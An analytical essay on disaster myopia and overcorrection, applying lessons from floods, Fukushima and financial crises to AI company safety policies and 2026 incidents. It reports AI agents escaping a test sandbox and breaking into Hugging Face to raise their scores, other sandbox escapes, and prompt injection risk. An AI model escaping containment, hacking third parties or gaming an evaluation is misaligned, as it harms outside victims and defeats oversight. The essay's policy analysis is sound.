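The homeowners made the opposite mistake about damage, which 47 percent underestimated and only 19 percent overestimated. People who had already suffered flood damage seemed to base their answers on what they had lost. Where the model predicted 1 percent more damage, people without that experience expected about 0.5 percent more, but those with it expected only about 0.25 percent more. An incident can therefore raise people's estimates of how likely another one is and distort their estimates of how much damage it would do. A company whose first serious AI failure does little harm might conclude that such failures are likely but mild.

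### What organizations learn from their own failures

Unlike homeowners, who cannot stop a hurricane, an organization that loses a rocket can change the design. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations around the world that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure.

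This is more encouraging than the evidence from floods, but rocket launches are unusually easy to learn from. Their failures are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010) and often lead to a thorough inquiry. After seven astronauts died on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews (strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*). Developers learn nothing from an AI safeguard's failure if no one notices it.

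This kind of research also has a statistical problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test in which the standard method found strong evidence of learning in simulated data, even though no organization in the data had learned anything.

Suppose many organizations each launch two rockets, and every launch has a 50 percent chance of failing. To allow for differences in skill, a researcher compares each organization only with itself, so only organizations with one failure and one success are useful. Among these, every failed first launch is followed by a success, and every successful one by a failure. Failure therefore seems to always lead to improvement, even though every result was due to chance. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies better methods to data on liver transplants and reports no direct evidence of learning from failure.

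Organizations may also learn a lesson and later stop applying it. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, describe makers of medical products that focus on safety after a serious error, then gradually shift their attention to other goals until another error occurs. Such a firm might still know exactly how to prevent the error but give the risk less weight. In that case, a survey of its engineers' risk estimates might not reveal the problem.

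NASA made many changes after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 concluded that the agency had still not fixed the organizational causes of the first disaster. These included schedule pressure and a habit of accepting known faults because earlier flights had survived them.

### When the precaution does harm

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Botzen and colleagues cite this as an example of the availability heuristic, since tighter security had made flying safer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that about 350 additional people died on the roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the number aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated that there were about 1,500 additional road deaths in the first year after the attacks.

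Gigerenzer reached these figures by comparing fatal crashes with the average for the same months in earlier years, and he assumed that people avoiding planes caused the excess. Jenny Su and colleagues disputed this in 2009, finding that the additional deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks. They suggested that stress had made people there drive worse. If they are right, fear still caused deaths, but not by leading people to drive instead of fly. It is also hard to call every canceled flight an overcorrection, because in the first weeks nobody knew whether more attacks would follow.

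Governments made larger and longer-lasting changes after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, and Germany decided to close all its reactors. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives an estimate of 130 additional cancer deaths from the accident's radiation, which is probably too few to detect.

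Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, argue that Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident killed more people than the accident itself. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. Neidell and his co-authors estimate that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold less than a third of Japan's population.

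The estimate assumes that the shutdown caused the rise in prices, and it depends on separating the effect of prices from the effect of the government's campaigns to save electricity. It also leaves out the benefit of a lower risk of another accident. That benefit is hard to measure but was not zero, since Fukushima had revealed weaknesses in how Japanese utilities prepared for earthquakes and tsunamis. A pause to inspect the other plants was reasonable, but keeping nearly all of them closed for years is harder to defend.

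*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants produced much of the replacement electricity. The estimate assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors running. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it encouraged investment in renewable energy, in which case the estimate is too high.

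The German decision also had reasons other than fear of another Fukushima. A 2002 law had already set out a gradual end to nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. The accident provided little evidence about German plants, which face no comparable tsunami risk, but it showed that a rich country with long nuclear experience could lose control of several reactors at once.

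In all three cases, the harm from the precaution was much harder to see than the harm that prompted it. Nobody can name the people who died because electricity was expensive. If a developer withholds a useful AI model after a failure, the people it would have helped will be just as hard to identify, so the developer may not notice when its caution has become excessive.

### Laws made in a crisis

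The law professor John Coffee describes a similar pattern in financial regulation, which he calls the "regulatory sine curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), his article on the main US law passed after the 2008 crisis, he argues that regulation tightens after a crash and loosens as the public loses interest. Investors and taxpayers are numerous but poorly organized, and they pay attention only when they have just lost money. Banks have a lasting interest in the rules and can afford to lobby for years. Once public anger fades, they win exemptions, delay the detailed rules and keep regulators short of money, until the next crash starts the cycle again.

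Disaster myopia could explain the curve, but lobbyists and legislators could also weaken the rules while knowing exactly how likely another crisis was. In 2018, ten years after the crisis, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed in 2023. People still disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it.

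Roberta Romano, also a law professor, thinks that laws made in a crisis are likely to be bad. Her main example, in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), is the law that Congress passed almost unanimously in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Legislators had to act quickly and knew little about what would work, so they took up proposals that advocates had been promoting for years, including a ban on accounting firms selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Romano reviewed the research and found that most studies had detected no link between such consulting and poor audits. Crisis laws are also hard to repeal, so her argument leads to proposals for giving them an expiry date.

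Coffee replies that serious reform passes only after a crisis. In calm periods the industry can block it, so the realistic alternative to a flawed law is usually no law. He also expects that an expiry date would let the industry remove the rules once the public had stopped paying attention.

The two arguments are compatible. If laws pass only in a crisis, and legislators then adopt whatever proposals are ready, the quality of a law depends on how well people prepared the proposals before the crisis. Romano's evidence shows that poor preparation leads to poor laws.

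### When a shock led to lasting, well-aimed rules

AI policy researchers have looked to other technologies for guidance on what a serious AI incident might lead to. AI Impacts rated past shocks by how much harm they did and how relevant they were to the policies campaigners wanted.

| Shock | Relevance | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers expose the Tuskegee syphilis study, 1972 | High | Significant, local | A 1974 US law that led to ethics boards for research on people |
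| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | High | Too small to measure | Tighter safety rules, and no new US plants for decades |
| Scientists find the ozone hole, 1985 | High | Significant, regional | A 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | High | Catastrophic locally, significant regionally | Two treaties on nuclear accidents, and Italy closed its plants |
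| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | High | Significant, local | A 1990 US law phasing in double hulls for tankers |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Low | Significant, regional | Opposition to genetically modified crops, and an effective EU moratorium |
| COVID-19 and the possibility of a laboratory leak | Unclear | Significant, global | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

The harm a disaster causes is a poor predictor of how strongly people respond to it. The Three Mile Island accident did no measurable harm to anyone's health but is linked to decades without new nuclear plants in the United States, although utilities had already canceled many planned plants before the accident. COVID-19 killed millions of people but hardly changed the rules on virus research.

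Poorly aimed rules can also last a long time. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals, not because of genetic modification. But the disease damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, and opposition to genetically modified crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many countries between 1996 and 1999. In 2023, AI Impacts described the resulting moratorium as still in place.

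The well-aimed rules in the table mostly followed events with a clear cause and a known remedy. An oil tanker with a second hull is less likely to spill its cargo when it hits a reef. Before governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, scientists had been warning about them since 1974, the United Nations already had a forum for negotiations, and the leading manufacturer was developing substitutes it could sell. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties within five months because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the trust of both sides in the Cold War. The treaties covered early warning and assistance, which had both been lacking when Soviet officials tried to hide the accident.

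Chatham House, a London policy institute, reached a similar conclusion in its work on preparing for an AI crisis. It compared three shocks and found that crises speed up the use of existing laws and institutions but seldom create new ones. After the 2008 crash, central banks and finance ministries could act at once, and new international rules included automatic triggers for closer supervision of the largest banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little new international regulation followed because no international body had the authority to act. During COVID-19, governments disagreed about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, with only a weak World Health Organization to coordinate them.

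These comparisons rest on a few famous cases, and the researchers knew how each one had turned out before they looked for the reasons. AI Impacts also warns that it researched some of its examples much less thoroughly than others. Still, the cases suggest that fault may be harder to establish for AI. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but when an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with the model, the company that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions or an attacker who manipulated it. The people and companies involved each have a reason to put the blame elsewhere.

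## How AI companies and governments acted in quiet periods and after failures

Bias may explain why an AI company changes its conduct, but the company may also have learned something, responded to a rival, or wanted to impress the public, investors or regulators.

There are few cases to study, and they are known because journalists, courts or the companies drew attention to them. Companies that kept their tests the same length are unlikely to be reported. It is also too early to see whether the precautions that followed the failures of mid-2026 will fade. Extra precautions lasted up to two years after hurricanes and up to nine years after floods, and less than five months have passed since the July break-in at Hugging Face.

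### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved said the testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had also committed to specialized tests, such as giving a model extra training to see how much it could then help with a biological weapon, but had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models.

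OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. If testers have a 2 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw on any given day, they have a 97 percent chance of finding it in 180 days, but only a 13 percent chance in a week. If automation lets them do 25 days' work in one day, their chance of finding it in a week rises to 97 percent. However, automation speeds up the search only for flaws that somebody has thought to test for. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after Chivers's article, OpenAI promised to combine automated tests with slower "deep dives" by experts.

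Competition is the best explanation for the shorter tests. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. There was no new evidence that newer models were safer, and the testers who complained evidently did not think they were. Years without a disaster may have made it easier for managers to accept shorter tests, but the reports do not show what managers believed about the risk.

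Short tests were still common in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described outside testers who reported getting days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to a model and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to maintain good relations with a company because it gives them access voluntarily. By then, longer tests before release would have solved only part of the problem, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing.

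### Lower standards if a rival takes more risk

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous ability if another developer releases a model with the same kind of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

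Critics saw a race to the bottom. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. But a reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get what they want from an unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI may inconvenience honest users without stopping the criminals.

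That argument works for misuse but not for a model that causes harm on its own, because a rival's harmful model does not make OpenAI's safer. The word "meaningfully" is also hard to define. Suppose a rival's release has raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from zero to 2 percent, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise it to 2.1 percent. The increase is only a twentieth of the existing risk, but it adds $10 million a year in expected damage, the same amount it would add if the rival did not exist. If five companies each weakened their safeguards on the same reasoning, together they would add half a percentage point to the yearly chance.

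The clause is openly a response to competition. It assumes that a rival's release makes the world more dangerous, so it does not suggest that OpenAI had come to think the risk was small.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as using AI for political manipulation, as a risk to test for before release. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One independent safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models were getting closer to posing them.

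### What Anthropic loosened and added in 2026

Anthropic has made a longer series of changes to its safety framework. It described the first version, from September 2023, as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third main version, took effect on February 24 and dropped that language. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

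| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Protecting model weights from hostile governments | A commitment by Anthropic for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | First threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a model that could double the pace of AI progress |
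| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | A separate category |
| Reports | Safety documents for individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safety work | Broad standards that Anthropic had barely defined | Specific public goals, which are not binding |

The existing safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

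Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

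The dates suggest that Anthropic weakened its safety rules gradually. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen them only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cases where any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to stop. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it removed the entry-level researcher threshold, the company said its newest model had not reached that threshold but that this was becoming hard to rule out (Anthropic, 2026, list of updates).

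Competition and real difficulty in measuring models' abilities explain most of Anthropic's rewrite of its threshold. Raising a threshold as models approach it would fit disaster myopia, but Anthropic did not claim that the danger had shrunk. It had also already promised to report on sabotage risk for stronger models instead of relying on its own judgment about the threshold. And the old threshold gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached it, because admitting it would have brought burdensome duties.

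Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks fits disaster myopia somewhat better, because the company stopped mentioning the risk in its main policy shortly before the risk became prominent. Earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment, and version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Five months after version 3.0, AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems, but the damage was far from catastrophic, so Anthropic may still have been right.

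Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to think that admitting to constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met at least one of its new public goals, finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

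### Getting used to known weaknesses

People can also become less careful about a fault they know about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her work on the space shuttle Challenger. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials knew of a problem with the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but repeatedly approved flights. In 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

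When an organization makes an exception to a safety rule and nothing bad happens, the next exception is easier to approve, and eventually the exception becomes normal practice. Disaster myopia grows while a danger is out of sight, but at NASA the warning signs kept appearing, and each safe landing made them seem more acceptable.

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. His main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page, and the system follows them. Companies knew that their models could not reliably resist this but still let agents act on untrusted text, and over time some dropped human checks because nothing had gone wrong. Rehberger wrote that "organizations confuse the absence of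 a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a hidden attack, and half of these attacks succeed. An agent then has about a 95 percent chance of reading 1,000 emails without a successful attack, so a clean record is very weak evidence that it can resist one. The record will be even less useful if attackers later take more interest in such agents.

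Rehberger did not measure how many companies had dropped human checks, or whether their agents had improved enough to justify it. Some companies may also have understood the danger and accepted it because their customers would bear most of the harm. Better evidence came from inside OpenAI. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an employee who said that models had previously broken out of sandboxes (isolated environments for running software that might misbehave) and that staff always tried to patch the holes. OpenAI did more about these escapes than NASA did about the O-rings, and it carefully monitored agents on its coding platform, but it kept running capable models on a separate evaluation system that it did not monitor by default.

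### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI tightened and then relaxed one set of precautions within a few months. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Over the next few weeks OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering. On October 14 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental-health problems, and that new tools would let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

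Two weeks later OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65 to 80 percent less often.

When OpenAI announced looser rules seven weeks after a lawsuit, it had new information about its safeguards and complaints from users who could switch to a competitor, so the decision did not necessarily reflect fading concern, even if the timing makes it look that way. The original restrictions were not necessarily an overcorrection, since it may be sensible to restrict everyone until a company can tell which users are vulnerable. But a 65 percent improvement would still leave about a third of the bad answers, so the figures were not enough to determine whether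 October was too early to loosen the rules.

Unlike a catastrophe, this kind of harm is common enough to measure. OpenAI had more than a million relevant conversations a week, so it could check within days whether a change had helped, and regulators could ask for the results.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), the Trump administration did this through export controls and forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

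Klonick does not mention an accident that led to the order, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened a month too late to have caused it. If officials acted on evidence of what the models could do, the order is a counterexample to the idea that governments wait for a disaster. The order could still have been excessive. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that export controls were already working as a kill switch for advanced AI, and that this raised serious due process problems. If a government does not have to publish its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether its response was proportionate.

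The order did not keep Anthropic's strongest models from the public for long. By November the company had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's pauses after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would improve their scores. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

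This incident should have changed people's estimates less if they already knew of similar ones. The employee who spoke to Booth said it felt like "a big warning shot" to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. By the formula used earlier, someone whose estimate of the rate had the weight of one past incident should double it, while someone whose estimate had the weight of ten should raise it by a tenth. OpenAI's staff therefore had little reason to think escapes were much more frequent than they had thought. They had more reason to revise their view of how much harm an escape could do, since this one had reached another company.

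OpenAI announced its pause on August 18, four weeks after the disclosure. The delay suggests that the company was responding at least partly to the early evidence about Astra's abilities, since a purely emotional reaction to the break-in would probably have come sooner. The pause interrupted an unusually busy period, with the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August at its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). At a fixed failure rate per experiment, this increase would have produced more failures each week.

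In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists measures that remained after work resumed. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also introduced written safety cases and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

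New information explains the second pause best, because a specific failure came first and the lasting changes addressed its cause. Public relations may have affected the timing and the announcements, but cutting off internet access during training also has practical drawbacks. The pauses were short, and it is hard to call them an overcorrection without knowing what OpenAI's staff found during them. The measures that remained will better test whether OpenAI remembers the failure, particularly if they become inconvenient during a year without escapes.

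In August, Anthropic had seen no need for a pause. On November 30, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was overtaking people in one field after another.

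In February, when no prominent failure had occurred, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. In April it added to its policy that it remained free to pause, and in November it held back models without any such promise in place. A company's written rules can be a poor guide to what it will do, since it may act more or less cautiously than they suggest.

### Investigations, lawsuits and bills

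The break-in led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

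Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, decided not to sue OpenAI over the hack of his company. He instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also thought existing laws on cyberattacks were probably sufficient, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*.

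U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act on July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to slow down or shut off their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Because the bill appeared within a day, some form of it almost certainly existed before the disclosure, like the proposals that Roberta Romano traced in crisis-era financial law.

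The industry organized almost as quickly. Within a week, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defense, and many of them had signed a letter urging the government not to ban models with downloadable weights (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). If John Coffee's account of financial reform also applies here, such groups will still be lobbying after most of the public has lost interest.

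The incident also exposed a gap in existing law. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The New York bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that an earlier version would have covered the break-in and that companies had lobbied to weaken the bill. High reporting thresholds make incidents look rarer than they are, because near misses are the most likely to fall below them.

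Other proposals concern what companies do before releasing a model. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the summer's failures happened during research and testing, so rules for finished products would not have prevented them. Amodei's outline for legislation includes risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had already voluntarily accepted evaluators inside the company, and a White House accord encouraged other companies to do the same.

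### A warning or a sales pitch

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Booth that the July incident was "an important wake-up call". He asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. On this view, luck limited the damage, and a similar failure in a hospital or power grid could have been far worse.

Klonick thinks this reading helps the company that caused the problem. She says OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, because it described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own products. She thinks the evidence points to an ordinary company that cut corners. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test and set up its containment badly, and nobody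 outside the company was checking.

Klonick worries that the wrong diagnosis will lead to the wrong law. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, but OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity for days and could not have switched off what it did not know was running. She adds that bad rules are hard to replace once companies have built systems to comply with them, and gives website cookie notices as an example. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that talk of "rogue" agents could give OpenAI its legal defense.

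The two sides agree on some points. Klonick accepts that safety researchers had warned about this kind of event, and the Kill Switch Act includes an incident-reporting duty, one of the measures she wants. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company to improve a test score. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a public relations opportunity. But he also says the underlying problem, that models do what people ask in ways people do not want, is real and affects every company.

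The main disagreement is over whether competent engineers could have contained the models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the test environment was never fully isolated, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. If such isolation would have been enough, ordinary security rules would deal with most of the danger. The OpenAI employee doubted that anyone could patch every hole a creative AI might find. If so, companies may also need to limit which models they build or how quickly they build them.

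LawAI (2026) noted that by late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures. This makes carelessness at a single company a less convincing explanation, although all four organizations could have had weak security. The announcements also do not prove that failures had suddenly become more common, because the first disclosure gave other organizations a strong reason to search their own records, and they may have found older problems.

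### Whether incidents change anything for long

People who worry about AI catastrophe often use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster that could alert the public to the danger. Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, thinks it is a mistake to count on one. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and attribute the deaths to a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The next such event then shocks them less because they have heard of something similar.

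She argues that an incident changes people's minds only if they already understand what it would mean. ChatGPT changed her mind because she had studied the arguments about whether machines could learn language, and within months she left her job to campaign. She therefore wants campaigners to spend their time explaining the risk now.

Some earlier incidents did pass as she describes. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives the example of GTG-1002, a 2025 hacking operation that used Anthropic's Claude and that people had nearly forgotten by the new year. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox and posted on public web pages, which drew little reaction from the media or policymakers. The escape was a near miss, similar to the July break-in but without an outside victim.

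The July incident has had more effect so far. OpenAI admitted responsibility within a week, which made the cause clear and avoided much of the confusion in Elmore's scenario. People still disagreed about what the incident meant, as Elmore would expect, but within four months it had contributed to a pause, new controls, several investigations and a lawsuit. Further incidents occurred during those months, so we can't know what would have happened if the news had stopped.

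One reply to Elmore draws on political scientists' long-standing research into "focusing events", which briefly create opportunities for new policy. If policy changes in bursts, campaigners should prepare bills and alliances for those moments as well as persuading people steadily. Elmore accepts that preparation matters, so the disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort.

Another reply is that accidents are useful even if they persuade nobody. Air crash investigators already have public support for making planes safer, and they study crashes to learn what failed. AI accidents could be useful in the same way if companies keep and share the records. Others worry that people will react too strongly. Some critics of a pause think the public minds deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers, which could delay a technology that saves lives.

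Others doubt that it would take a disaster for the world to take AI risk seriously. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and concern about AI was growing before July. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Job losses could also create pressure for regulation without a dramatic accident.

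The term "warning shot" is part of the problem. People call an event a warning shot only if it does little harm, which also makes it easy to dismiss as a bug that has been fixed. People who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot rarely specify what would count as one, so they can decide afterward that the latest incident did not. A company or legislature could avoid this by writing down beforehand which events would make it change its rules.

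## What forecasters and the public said before and after the 2026 incidents

Surveys let researchers ask people directly what they believe instead of having to infer it from their behavior. To measure how much an incident changed people's beliefs, a researcher would ask the same people the same question before the incident, soon after it, and again once public attention has faded.

Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent before an incident, 4 percent a month later, and 2 percent again after a quiet year. The quiet year justifies some decline, but usually not a full return to 2 percent, because the incident is still evidence. Either the panel overcorrected at 4 percent or it later gave the incident too little weight. Another way to check for overcorrection is to ask about a danger on which the incident has little bearing. If a break-in at a software company also raises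 estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, fear may have raised them more than the evidence justifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes close to this method. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About a quarter of participants changed their answer by more than a point, 15 percent upward and 11 percent downward, so many of the changes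 canceled out.

This question was about AI's importance, not its danger, but the answers show that opinions were already shifting before the July break-in at Hugging Face. A researcher would have to account for that earlier shift before attributing a later rise to the incident.

### What experts expected before July

LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and for a smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

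The median expert put the chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 at 62 percent, compared with 70 percent for the median superforecaster and 35 percent for the public. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts who already expected AI-driven cyberattacks had less reason than the public to change their minds in July.

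The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow, 5 percent if it is rapid, and 2 percent with no assumption about speed. An incident could therefore raise experts' overall estimate by persuading them that rapid progress is more likely, even if they thought each scenario exactly as dangerous as before. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2 percent estimate would imply a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. If the break-in persuaded experts that the chance was one in two, their overall estimate would rise to 3 percent.

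An incident could also lower forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They might reasonably see an alarming failure that does little damage as partly good news, and judge smaller disasters more likely but a catastrophe less likely.

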